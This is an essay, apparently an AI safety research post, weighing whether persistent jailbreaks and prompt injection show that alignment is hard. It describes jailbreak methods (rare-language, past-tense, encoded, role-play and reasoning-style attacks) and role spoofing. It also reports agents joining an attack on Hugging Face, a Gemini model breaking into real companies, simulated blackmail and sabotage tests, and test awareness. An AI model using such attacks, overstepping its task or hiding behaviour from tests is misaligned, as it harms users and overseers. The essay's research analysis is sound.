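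The post argues against "alignment by default", the view that capable models will pick up simple human values because the text they learn from is full of them. If that view is right, the rule against helping people cause obvious, serious harm should be among the easiest to teach. The rule is simple and common in training text, and developers reinforce it heavily because their companies lose money and reputation when a model breaks it. Models can also recognise that requests for such help are harmful.

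Yet people have bypassed the rule by translating a request into a rarely used language, changing its tense, encoding it or presenting it as a programming task. Anyone who understood the rule would apply it in all these cases. The post concludes that the models had learned something narrower, which produced the right refusals in training but not in these cases.

The fact that attackers adapt doesn't answer this argument, because whether an attacker's trick works depends on what the model has learned. If a model had learned the rule, translating a request wouldn't get around it, no matter how many people tried. So the argument depends on how crude the successful attacks are, and hardly at all on how long attacks have lasted. Similarly, we would call a man violent if he hit people over a mild insult, but probably not if he did it only after someone drugged him.

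Crude attacks now work much less often on the best models, although they still broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in July 2026. But resistance to a familiar trick is rather weak evidence that a model has learned the rule it is meant to follow, because the model may resist only because it has seen the trick before. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) studied six OpenAI models on which standard jailbreaks succeeded at most 4% of the time. An unfamiliar attack that imitated the style of the model's own reasoning succeeded on 17% to 52% of harmful requests with the three GPT-5 models, and on more than 80% with the other three.

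The LessWrong post also points out that even if developers ended jailbreaks, this would not prove that alignment was easy, because it would have taken them years of trial and error.

### Competing aims and narrow training

In 2023 Alexander Wei and colleagues proposed two causes of jailbreaks, competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. The objectives compete because a model is trained both to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. Generalisation is mismatched because the model learns abilities from a much wider range of text than its safety training covers. For example, it may be able to answer a harmful request in a rare language without having learned to refuse it. They doubted that scale alone would remove either cause, because a larger model can understand more kinds of disguised request and its safety training therefore has more to cover.

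Mismatched generalisation is close to what the LessWrong post describes, since the model has learned to refuse certain kinds of text rather than to avoid harm in general. Competing objectives suggest a milder problem, in which the model may have every aim its developer intended but give one too much weight. Similarly, a nurse who reads a patient's records to a worried caller cares about people but has the wrong priorities.

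Millière argues in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* that the most effective jailbreaks exploit conflicts between the norms of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. He calls current models' alignment shallow for two reasons. First, safety training makes harmful abilities harder to reach but leaves them in place, so a few more training examples can make them accessible again. Second, it strengthens particular responses to particular kinds of prompt without teaching the model how to decide which norm should take priority in an unfamiliar case, so the result depends on which norm the prompt's wording makes more prominent.

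People fall for similar tricks. A fraudster may phone an employee, pretend to be a colleague with an urgent deadline and ask for access to confidential files. But an employee who isn't under pressure can stop and consider what would happen if they refused, or whether they could help in some other way. Millière thinks this ability to deliberate is why people are usually harder to fool.

Millière concludes that skill at reasoning isn't enough to make a model resist jailbreaks. He tested R1, an early model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that reasons before answering. Its reasoning sometimes included a safety concern, but it gave the harmful answer anyway. OpenAI's o1, another reasoning model, did better than an older model on a standard jailbreak test but still failed against 28% of the jailbreaks. Millière sees more promise in training models to reason specifically about their safety rules.

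Millière is probably right about that, but too pessimistic in calling existing methods a nonstarter for preventing misuse. Longer reasoning and better filters have made the best recent models much harder to jailbreak, though filters don't improve the model's own dispositions.

### Whether the model recognises the harm

The LessWrong post relies heavily on the claim that models recognise a request as harmful even while they comply. Researchers can check this by looking inside small models whose parameters are public. A model converts the text of a request into long lists of numbers. Researchers average these lists over many harmful requests and over many harmless ones, then subtract one average from the other. The difference is a direction, and a new request's position along it shows how strongly the model represents that request as harmful.

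Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal in the internal activations of three models with seven or eight billion parameters. They then asked the models whether harmless instructions could cause harm. Shifting the activations along the harmfulness direction tended to change the models' answer from no to yes, while shifting them along the refusal direction generally left it at no. So a model can represent a request as harmful and still not refuse it.

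They then examined jailbreaks that had worked. The table shows the share of these prompts that each model still represented as harmful.

| Model | Gibberish added to the request | Ready-made template | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 100% | 42% |
| Llama 3 8B | 91% | 100% | 65% |
| Qwen2 7B | 100% | 54% | 75% |

In most of these cases the model hadn't mistaken a harmful request for a harmless one. Persuasion was the main exception. Between a quarter and rather more than half of the successful persuasive prompts looked harmless to the model.

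*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found similar variety in two slightly newer models. Asking the model to play a character without rules suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal on. Disguising a request as computer code suppressed both. Even when a model had missed the harm in the prompt, the harmfulness signal returned as the model wrote its answer, though only weakly for requests disguised as code. This late signal did not stop the model from answering.

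Chua and colleagues next trained the models so that the two signals would rise together, and average attack success fell to about a fifth of its former level. The true improvement is probably smaller, because they tested the models with standard attacks rather than attacks fitted to the new defence. Still, the result suggests that these models already had much of the knowledge they needed, but that it wasn't firmly connected to refusal.

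One result doesn't fit this explanation. When a second model reworded the request, the target model's harmfulness signal was off and its refusal signal was on, yet it complied. The two signals evidently don't determine everything the model does.

A model can also recognise that a request is harmful and still comply without any jailbreak. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, studied models that developers had trained further on subjects such as mathematics and programming. The models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of plainly harmful requests before this training, and to 60% to 95% afterwards. In a substantial share of these failures, the model argued itself out of refusing. For example, when a user asked how to steal customers' card details from a shop, one model supposed that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences, though the user hadn't said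 so. In more than 85% of the cases where a model argued itself out of refusing, it had correctly noted in its reasoning that the request was harmful.

This suggests that alignment requires much more than understanding human values, because the models still had that understanding when they stopped acting on it. But the damage was easy to repair. When Yong and Bach included just 50 examples of reasoning about safety in the training of one such model, it refused over 95% of harmful requests.

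None of these experiments shows exactly which aim was missing. The harmfulness direction may only track what people object to. A model that complies despite it might have no aim of avoiding harm, or one too weak to outweigh its aim of helping the user.

### The model as a victim of deception

A good person can do terrible things when given false information. One commenter on the LessWrong post mentions the novel *Ender's Game*, in which a boy destroys an alien planet because the adults in charge tell him the battle is a simulation. Another commenter applies the idea to a well-known jailbreak, in which the user claims that a late grandmother used to recite the recipe for napalm at bedtime. If that were true, the user would already know the recipe, and repeating it would do little harm. On this view, the assistant is gullible but not ill-intentioned. The commenter adds that a moral excuse could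 hardly work on a model that had not absorbed some moral system.

That last point counts against the idea that models have learned nothing but a list of forbidden topics. But deception can't explain jailbreaks in general, because many of them, such as requests in Zulu, contain no false story. The small models that Zhao and colleagues tested also represented most of the jailbreak prompts as harmful.

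Even some attacks that look like persuasion work through the style of the text, and the quality of the argument makes almost no difference. In an attack that imitated a model's own reasoning, Ye and colleagues replaced plausible justifications with absurd ones, such as the colour of the user's shirt. Success hardly changed, at 60% compared with 63%. When they kept the argument but rewrote it in a different style, success fell from 61% to 10%.

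Millière adds that many successful stories are plausible, and that helping would be wrong even if they were true. A student might really need to practise for a school debate, but that wouldn't justify writing a hateful speech for them. This suggests asking whether a decent, well-informed person would help if the user's story were true. If so, the model was deceived about the facts. If not, it gave too much weight to being helpful, which is a fault in its aims.

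Gullibility is still a serious weakness. A pharmacist who accepts every forged prescription may mean no harm, but shouldn't be trusted with morphine. Greater ability might fix gullibility, since a more capable model should be better at spotting lies, but there is less reason to expect it to correct a model's priorities.

### A different character answers

The harmful answer may come from a character other than the assistant. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares a language model to an author. In the first stage of training, the model learns to write many characters because it predicts text by and about all sorts of people. Later training selects one of them, the helpful Assistant, and refines it. On this view, a role-play jailbreak gets the model to write a different character, so the Assistant's values could be good even when the model gives a harmful answer.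 Wolf and colleagues' theorem uses a simple version of the same idea, treating the model as a mixture of well-behaved and ill-behaved writers.

One of the post's commenters therefore thinks it is a mistake to ask whether a language model is aligned, like asking whether the human race is left-handed, because the answer depends on which character you mean.

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) found evidence for this account in three open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers had each model play 275 characters and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes internally. The activations differed mainly by how closely the character resembled the Assistant, with consultants and reviewers near one end and ghosts and bards near the other. When prompted to play a character likely to go along with harmful requests, the models gave harmful answers 65% to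 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% without the character. When the researchers kept the activations of two of the models from moving too far from the Assistant's usual range, harmful answers fell by nearly 60%, with no loss of ability on their tests.

Models also drifted away from the Assistant when nobody was trying to jailbreak them. In simulated conversations, they stayed close to it when discussing programming but moved away when the user described emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. A drifting model doesn't always behave badly, since the activations for an angel are about as far from the Assistant as those for a demon. But harmful answers were very rare close to the Assistant and more common further away.

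The post accepts much of this but replies that users need the whole system to be safe. Alignment by default would then have to mean that developers can easily give the Assistant good values and that the Assistant will stay in charge despite realistic attempts to displace it. The post treats jailbreaks as strong evidence that the Assistant doesn't stay in charge, but only weak evidence that its values are bad. That seems about right, and it is a much narrower conclusion than the post's title suggests.

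The persona account isn't entirely reassuring either. Careless training can change the Assistant itself. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code, it also began, in unrelated conversations, to express a wish to harm people. Marks and colleagues explain that someone who secretly inserts security flaws is more likely to be malicious, so the training made the Assistant more like a malicious character. They also leave open whether the model has aims of its own beyond the characters it writes. If it does, we couldn't learn them from seeing the Assistant behave well or a villain behave badly.

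### Misuse and control

A jailbreak needs a person who wants the forbidden result, so it is natural to call it misuse. Quintin Pope sees users as the source of the pressure. His 2023 essay with Nora Belrose, *AI is easy to control*, goes further and describes jailbreaks as a way of controlling AI, since they get the model to do what the user wants.

Sam Marks, who later helped set out the persona selection model, disagreed in a comment on Steven Byrnes's *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023). The developer had wanted a model that would never say racist things, whatever anyone typed, but a little pressure made it say them. Marks wrote that the attacker had succeeded at alignment but the developer had failed. It is the developer's job to remove habits left over from the first stage of training, when the model learns to continue web text plausibly, and Marks suspected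 that such a habit was part of the cause.

Both descriptions are accurate, but they bear on different fears. A model that does what its latest user asks should somewhat reassure people who worry that AI will ignore everybody's wishes, but it offers little reassurance to a developer who hopes to give a model lasting goals, if a stranger can override them with a paragraph of text. Misuse and bad goals also call for different remedies. A company can address misuse by checking who its users are or blocking dangerous topics, but neither measure changes what the model is disposed to do.

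### Whose instructions count

Prompt injection has more to do with a model's confusion about who is speaking than with its willingness to do harm. In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) separated the two by giving models a set of mostly malicious tasks, either as direct requests from the user or in text from an outside source that imitated a user message.

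| Model | Carried out when the user asked | Carried out when outside text imitated the user |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% |

Claude Opus 5 left about 70% of requests undone, whether they were planted or real. Its standards seem to have stayed the same, but it was wrong about who was asking. When the tasks were harmless, such as adding a meeting to a calendar, the attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro (72.5%). These rates are higher than in most tests of recent models, partly because the researchers let the attacker's text through unaltered, whereas some real tools would filter it.

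A model's mistake about who sent a message is surprising because the software around the model labels the start and sender of each message with special markers. Outside text can't reproduce these markers, and a very small network could learn to rely on them. But in ordinary training, the markers nearly always agree with other clues, such as style and layout. Users tend to write short requests, for example, while tools return data. A model that relied on style or layout would do just as well in training as one that relied on the markers, and would go wrong only when somebody forged the style or layout.

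Ye and colleagues measured this confusion. They put identical passages under different labels, such as "user" or "tool", and trained a simple detector to identify the label from a model's internal numbers. They then gave one model a conversation with every part labelled as the user's, and the detector rated the passages written like reasoning as 85% likely to be the model's own thoughts. In 1,000 attempts to make assistants leak data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time when the detector found the least confusion and 70% when it found the most.

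Training a model against one kind of forgery may make it more vulnerable to another. In a small artificial setting, Edelman and colleagues found that a model trained to resist imitations of style became more vulnerable to imitations of layout. They had more success with a detector that compares the sender a model seems to infer with the sender the software has on record.

A successful injection shows little about whether a model has good goals, because the model may be trying to serve its user. It does show that models can learn the wrong clues about who sent a message, even though developers know exactly who sent every message in their training data. Developers can't label good values nearly as precisely, so it would be unwise to assume that a model that behaves well in training has learned the values they had in mind. An injection can also reveal bad priorities if the model does something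 it should refuse to do for anyone, including its user.

### Carlini's one-way inference

Attacks can be informative even for people who worry only about accidents. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk to alignment researchers, Carlini argued that if a deliberate attacker can't cause a failure, chance won't either. The attacker could have tried any input that could turn up by accident.

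An attacker's success doesn't show that the model would fail without an attacker. If the worst-case failure over a set of inputs is 0, the average must also be 0, but if the worst case is 1, the average could be anything from 0 to 1. Lu and colleagues' role-play prompts succeeded most of the time, yet the same models gave harmful answers to at most 4.5% of the questions when nobody asked them to play a character.

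Failed attacks are reassuring only if the attacker is extremely good, because a weak one can fail while the flaw remains. Carlini said that he could find out in two days whether a defence for an image classifier worked, but that he didn't think anyone knew how to do this for a language model. The attacker must also reproduce every situation the model will face. A model might behave badly only after running a power station for a year, and testers can't easily recreate that.

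To find out whether a model fails unprompted, developers have to watch it when nobody is attacking. The drift in emotional conversations is evidence of this kind, and so are the models that argued themselves out of refusing in Yong and Bach's experiment, although there the user still had to ask for something harmful. Both are better evidence about a model's dispositions than a clever jailbreak with a much higher success rate.

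Carlini also advised alignment researchers to choose their problem carefully. Image researchers had written more than 9,000 papers on adversarial examples with very limited progress, and he expected any alignment plan to fail if it also required solving them. A plan for giving models good goals requires this if it works only when no possible input can make the model misbehave, but not if the model needs to behave well only in situations it will actually meet.

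The table sets out what each kind of failure can reveal about a model's goals.

| Type of failure | Likely cause | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered image | The classifier relies on patterns that people don't notice | How it recognises things, but almost nothing about goals | Whether the same kind of learning would distort a goal |
| Gibberish added to a request | The text suppresses refusal but not recognition of harm | The model's refusals are only loosely tied to what it recognises | Whether anything in ordinary use has the same effect |
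| Request in a rare language or in code | Safety training covers fewer inputs than the model's abilities do | The model learned a narrower rule than the developer intended, especially if the disguise is crude | Whether the model recognised the harm before it began to answer |
| False story or emotional appeal | Deception, or too much weight on being helpful | Bad priorities, if helping would be wrong even were the story true | Whether a less gullible model would have refused |
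| Role-play | The model writes a character other than the Assistant | How easily a user can displace the Assistant | What the Assistant itself is disposed to do |
| Planted text that imitates the user | The model mistakes who is speaking | Which clues the model learned to trust | Whether it would knowingly act against its user |
| Plainly harmful request with no trick | The model's disposition to refuse is weak or missing | Bad priorities, with no attack to blame | Whether it would cause harm that nobody had asked for |
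| Drift in an ordinary conversation | Training ties the model only loosely to the Assistant | Harmful behaviour that can arise without an attacker | Whether it reflects a lasting aim or a passing role |

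## How much persistence should change an estimate of alignment difficulty

Two people who disagree about how hard it is to give a model good goals may both have expected jailbreaks to last. If so, neither has much reason to change their mind when they do. How far an observation should move an estimate depends on how much more probable the observation is under one hypothesis than under another, which is called the likelihood ratio.

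### Evidence that both sides expected

The calculation is easiest with odds:

new odds = old odds × P(observation if alignment is hard) ÷ P(observation if alignment is easy)

Here, goal alignment is "hard" if steadily improving versions of today's training would usually fail to give a very capable model the goals its developers intend, and "easy" if they would usually succeed. These two hypotheses are enough to show the arithmetic, though the actual difficulty could be somewhere in between.

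Suppose, for illustration, that the odds start even and that attacks would persist with probability 0.98 if alignment were hard and 0.95 if it were easy. The likelihood ratio is 0.98 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.03, so persistence raises the probability that alignment is hard from 50% to about 51%. If the attacks disappeared instead, the ratio would be 0.02 ÷ 0.05, or 0.4, and the probability would fall to about 29%.

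Persistence has so little effect on the estimate because it was likely under both hypotheses. A probability can't exceed 1, so if persistence has a probability of 0.95 under the easy hypothesis, it can be at most about 5% more likely under any other. Disappearance was unlikely under both hypotheses, but it was two and a half times as likely under the easy one as under the hard one.

The 0.95 is the more debatable of the two numbers. It is high because attackers revise their methods and even a well-meaning model can be deceived. Someone who accepts the inner-misalignment argument would choose a lower figure, because on that view a model that had really learned a rule would also apply it to a disguised request. The table keeps the 0.98 fixed and varies the 0.95.

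| Chance that attacks persist if alignment is easy | Estimate that it is hard, if they persist | Estimate that it is hard, if they disappear |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 51% | 29% |
| 0.80 | 55% | 9% |
| 0.50 | 66% | 4% |

A figure of 0.50 seems too low if "persist" means only that someone can still find a working attack, but it is easier to defend if "persist" means that translating a request into Zulu still works.

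The years of persistence aren't independent evidence, because once attacks have lasted nine years, both sides expect a tenth, whatever they thought at the start. Treating ten years as independent observations, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.03, would overstate the evidence and move the estimate from 50% to about 58%. Altered images, jailbreaks and prompt injection aren't three independent observations either, because whatever keeps one going may well keep the others going.

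The drop to 29% also depends on why the attacks ended. If a company stopped jailbreaks by refusing to discuss chemistry with anyone, that result would be about equally likely whether alignment was hard or easy, so it shouldn't change the estimate.

### A tally of ten problems

Another way to form an estimate is to look at how often scale has solved problems in machine learning. If it has solved most of them, perhaps it will solve this one too. The list below is invented, and others could reasonably choose different problems or mark them differently.

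| Problem | Does an opponent adapt to the model? | Has scale largely solved it? |
|---|---|---|
| Writing grammatical sentences | No | Yes |
| Translating between major languages | No | Yes |
| Summarising a document | No | Yes |
| Answering common-sense questions | No | Yes |
| Transcribing clear speech | No | Yes |
| Beating people at chess | Yes | Yes |
| Classifying altered images | Yes | No |
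| Resisting jailbreaks | Yes | No |
| Resisting prompt injection | Yes | No |
| Not making up facts | No | No |

Scale has solved six of the ten problems, or 60%. Three of the ten are attacks, which we could exclude because there is no attacker when a developer trains a model's goals. Scale would then have solved six of the remaining seven, or 86%, but the increase comes entirely from changing which problems we count.

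The rule for dropping problems has to apply to successes too, because dropping only the failures can make any record look good. Chess should also be dropped, since a player can study a program's past games and prepare for them. That leaves five of six, or 83%. Dropping chess makes little difference here, but the effect would be large on a list with several such successes.

Six problems are also too few to support a figure like 83%. A standard correction, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure before dividing. The full list then gives 7 out of 12, or 58%, and the shortened one gives 6 out of 8, or 75%, so the attacks still make a difference, but a smaller one. Including reward hacking, an eleventh problem that is unsolved and has no outside attacker, in the shortened list lowers its corrected figure to 67%.

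The bigger difficulty is that a tally treats every problem as equally relevant. Goal alignment is more like getting a model not to make up facts than like translation, because with both goals and facts the model may have the knowledge it needs without being disposed to act on it. Making up facts, or hallucination, is at least becoming less common. Zvi Mowshowitz, summarising Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, writes that hallucination rates fell by more than two-thirds. Deliberate training may have contributed as much to that drop as scale did.

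Leaving the attacks out of the estimate removes a bad reason for pessimism. But most of the remaining successes are on problems where anyone can easily check the answer, so they don't justify optimism.

### Details that separate the hypotheses

"Attacks still work" is a very coarse observation. More detailed ones can be much more probable under one hypothesis than the other.

The measured effort needed to attack some models has risen steeply, mostly where developers built filters, and a company can build a good filter whether or not it can give a model good goals. A rise somewhere the developer had done no work would be more informative. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse help with biological weapons, adds no filter, and finds that attacks asking about explosives have also become much harder. If the probability of this is 0.6 when alignment is easy and 0.3 when it is hard, the estimated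 probability that alignment is hard falls from 50% to 33%. If resistance doesn't spread, it rises to 64%.

How crude the successful attacks are matters even more. Suppose a model refuses a request in the present tense but complies when it is rephrased in the past tense. A model that had learned to avoid harm shouldn't make that mistake, so we might give this failure a probability of 0.6 if alignment is hard and 0.2 if it is easy, which would raise an estimate of 50% to 75%. Now suppose the only attack anyone can find is a page of gibberish that a computer assembled after a million attempts. That is likely either way, say 0.95 if alignment is hard and 0.90 if it is easy, so the estimate would rise only to 51%. Both cases would count equally in a tally of broken models.

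A crude attack may work because the developer hardly tried to prevent it, so the most informative cases come from developers who did try. A model's resistance to an attack also shows little unless the attack is new to the model.

We can also ask whether a repair carries over to cases it wasn't designed for. Researchers at Anthropic found leading models taking harmful actions in simulated settings that involved blackmail, corporate espionage and murder. The company later reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, but a follow-up explored many other simulated workplaces and found concerning behaviour in some. This is somewhat similar to what happened with KataGo, which beat the old attacks after its repairs but lost to new ones, although nobody was trying to defeat the model in the workplace simulations.

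The failures found after the repair are weaker evidence of a narrow repair than they seem, because the researchers searched broadly, and a broad enough search will probably find failures in any model. The failure rate in settings chosen before the repair would be better evidence. Suppose training cuts blackmail from 80% of runs to 1%. If failures in a dozen unrelated settings also fall from 20% to 2%, the model has probably learned something general, but if they stay at 20%, it has learned only about blackmail.

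### Failures with no attacker

Nobody can explain away a failure by pointing to a clever attacker if there wasn't one. In 2026 there was evidence of this kind on both sides:

- OpenAI disclosed six cases of unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models in September, and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reported another four in October.
- METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that agents joined July's attack on Hugging Face despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks.
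- Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, reported that Google's model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it.

Incidents like OpenAI's are worrying, but we should expect some of these too. If agents carry out ten million tasks and misbehave in one per million, there will be about ten incidents to publish. OpenAI cautioned that its reports describe individual instances and don't show how often misalignment occurs, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*. Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, also describes the company's plan to publish such cases regularly. These reports would be much more useful if OpenAI also published the number of tasks.

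The Hugging Face attack was harder to predict. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls it a major warning shot. But a surprising event isn't necessarily strong evidence that alignment is hard. If an event had a probability of 0.02 under the hard hypothesis and 0.01 under the easy one, it would surprise everybody, but it would only raise the probability of the hard hypothesis from 50% to 67%. If its probability under the easy hypothesis were 0.002 instead, the increase would be to 91%. So the investigator's surprise shows that somebody should revise their picture of what agents do, but not how much of that revision should concern the difficulty of alignment.

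Some details make the attack less informative about finished products. Many of the agents that looked for ways to cheat had accidentally been given impossible tasks. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype the company never intended to release. That is only partly reassuring, since companies also give their internal models real work.

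Rates from planned tests are easier to interpret than incidents. *Gram* (2026), a Google DeepMind study, put Gemini models in 17 simulated settings that gave them an incentive for sabotage, and they misbehaved in about 2–3% of runs. Many of these cases came from what the researchers call overeagerness, where the model took a role too far or pursued its task too hard. That is a fault, but it looks more like giving one aim too much weight than like having a hidden aim. *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, by Kirk, Souly and colleagues, gave four Claude models opportunities to undermine safety research and found no unprompted sabotage.

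These clean results are weaker evidence if the models knew they were being tested, since a model with bad goals could then behave well on purpose. According to Mowshowitz, Argon is much more aware of being tested than its predecessors, and the evidence on how much this affected its results is mixed.

Behaviour outside the planned tests was mixed too. TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* reports that agents that testers identified as Argon tried to break into a real website after the testers gave them an impossible task and told them never to give up, though the site's owner did not verify which model was involved. In May, a Gemini model taking a security test broke into the systems of three real companies, believing they were part of the test. Google said the model stopped in all three cases, according to The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*. An estimate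 of alignment difficulty has to count the break-ins against the model and the stopping in its favour.

### Counting the quiet weeks

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks that people who worry about alignment often overlook favourable evidence. His example in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* is Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that alarmed users in 2023. People took Sydney as evidence that alignment is hard, but they didn't take the shortage of similar cases since as evidence that it is easy. They also count strange behaviour in unfamiliar situations as evidence of difficulty, while ignoring the many unfamiliar situations in which models behave well. Someone may use such incidents only to illustrate a view they already hold, but if they claim to learn from the bad cases, Carlsmith says, they should learn from the good ones too.

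He is right as a matter of arithmetic. If seeing an incident would raise your estimate, not seeing one must lower it, or your estimate could only rise. But the two changes need not be the same size, and Carlsmith notes that how far to update is a separate question.

Suppose a serious incident has a 2% chance of happening in any given week if alignment is hard and a 1% chance if it is easy. One incident doubles the odds that alignment is hard, raising the estimate from 50% to 67%. One quiet week multiplies the odds by 0.98 ÷ 0.99, lowering the estimate from 50% to 49.7%, so it takes about 68 quiet weeks to cancel out one incident. A person can therefore reasonably react strongly to an incident and barely react to a quiet week, as long as they eventually add up the quiet weeks.

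A week can also seem quiet because nobody noticed what happened. OpenAI classed two of the incidents it disclosed in October as critical, but Forlini reports that the company did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened. If only half of all serious incidents become known, it takes about 138 apparently quiet weeks to offset the evidence from one reported incident. But OpenAI found its six September cases during training or evaluation, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*, so it does catch some problems before its customers do.

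Carlsmith also thinks that when models have deceived people or resisted being shut down, they have mostly done so for reasons a person can understand, such as finishing a task or staying in a role. He had seen no especially worrying case of a model going rogue to pursue a strange goal of its own, though he warned that this could change fast. The Hugging Face agents fit his description fairly well, since they did something alarming to get a passing mark.

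### The inputs a model actually meets

Carlsmith's essay is largely a reply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They argue that training gives a model a complicated mix of alien drives that happen to produce good behaviour in training but would produce disaster in a much more powerful system. Carlsmith finds it plausible that the drives are alien, but he thinks the book too often treats imperfect behaviour in some conceivable situation as though it were catastrophic behaviour in a situation the model will face.

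He calls an input dangerous if it gives the model a real opportunity to go rogue, for instance by resisting shutdown or seizing power. On the dangerous inputs that a model actually receives, he asks that it either follow its instructions or do something else that isn't catastrophic. A model that responds to a strange opportunity by writing nonsense has failed, but not catastrophically.

He draws a comparison with image classifiers. Altered pictures that wouldn't fool a person can still fool them, so they evidently don't recognise cats the way we do. But they can be reliable enough for real use, including on photographs unlike those they trained on. He thinks a model may be doing a similar job when it sorts its options into those its instructions allow and those they forbid.

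He illustrates this with a model that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some odd cases. Two honest people, Bob and Sally, would also disagree about some bizarre hypothetical cases, but we don't conclude that Bob will lie the first time something unusual happens. Similarly, the mismatch makes the model harder to predict, but it doesn't mean the model will fail when it matters.

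If Carlsmith is right, lasting adversarial examples are weak evidence about alignment, for a reason unrelated to attackers getting better. These examples show that a classifier has learned something other than the human concept, and the same may be true of a model's goals. But safety requires only that what the model learned be close enough to the human concept on the inputs it encounters, and failures on inputs it never encounters are little evidence about whether it is.

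Small errors would matter far more if we wanted a model to reshape the world according to its values. Carlsmith compares recognising a cat with producing the most catlike image possible. A slightly wrong concept is usually good enough for recognising a cat, but producing the most catlike image pushes the concept to its extreme, where a small error can become enormous. He wants models to treat honesty as an honest person does, as a test that a plan must pass rather than a quantity to maximise.

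### Rare inputs with high stakes

However, very rare inputs may be the ones that matter. Suppose agents carry out a hundred million tasks a day, and one task in ten million gives an agent a real opportunity to escape its developer's control. Agents would then have ten such opportunities a day, and random testing would almost certainly miss them.

Good behaviour on the other tasks may be weak evidence about those ten. A model that would misbehave only when it had a real chance of succeeding would behave well the rest of the time, just as a good model would. Both hypotheses then predict the same weeks without incident, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The same reasoning made persistent attacks very weak evidence, and here it weakens the optimist's case. It also limits the pessimist, since a theory on which ordinary behaviour is uninformative can't gain much support from Sydney.

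Yudkowsky and Soares argue that situations radically unlike a model's training won't stay rare. Today's models may face them only occasionally, but a superintelligent one would face them constantly because it would have so many more options. They compare this with evolution. Human desires reliably led people to have children until contraception let them satisfy the same desires without having children.

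A model may also search for gaps in its own restraints, which AI safety researchers call the "nearest unblocked neighbour" problem. Suppose a model pursues a long-term goal but also avoids lying. While planning, it may find a way to gain power that doesn't count as lying in the exact sense it learned. Its choice of plan then leads it towards cases where that concept is faulty, much as a jailbreaker looks for requests that safety training missed. The inputs it meets are no longer a random sample, because the model has helped to choose them.

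Carlsmith considers this one of the main obstacles to his approach. He thinks it is worst when a model has so many routes to power that blocking some leaves plenty of others. Developers can reduce the number of routes, and he expects the most important kinds of rogue behaviour to be fairly easy to identify in advance. He also doubts that the jump from safe to dangerous situations has to be large. Developers could increase a model's abilities only while it has no real opportunity to go rogue, then train and test it at its new level before trusting it with anything serious.

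That would help, but it wouldn't remove the jump, because the first real opportunity would still differ from every rehearsal in being real. Carlsmith accepts that the standard of reliability should be radically higher than for an image classifier, and that developers must succeed on the first attempt that matters. He is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that they can, mainly with models of intermediate ability that could then help with alignment research. But he calls it extremely dangerous to rely on alien drives in a model smarter than we are.

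If the rare opportunities are what matter, the best evidence comes from tests that imitate them. Suppose a model with good goals would pass a convincing set of such tests with probability 0.95, and a model whose training had gone wrong would pass with probability 0.5. A pass would then lower a 50% estimate that the model's training had failed to about 34%. In the earlier example, it took more than a year of quiet weeks to move an estimate that far. But as models get better at spotting tests, a model whose training had gone wrong becomes more likely to pass, so a pass is weaker evidence.
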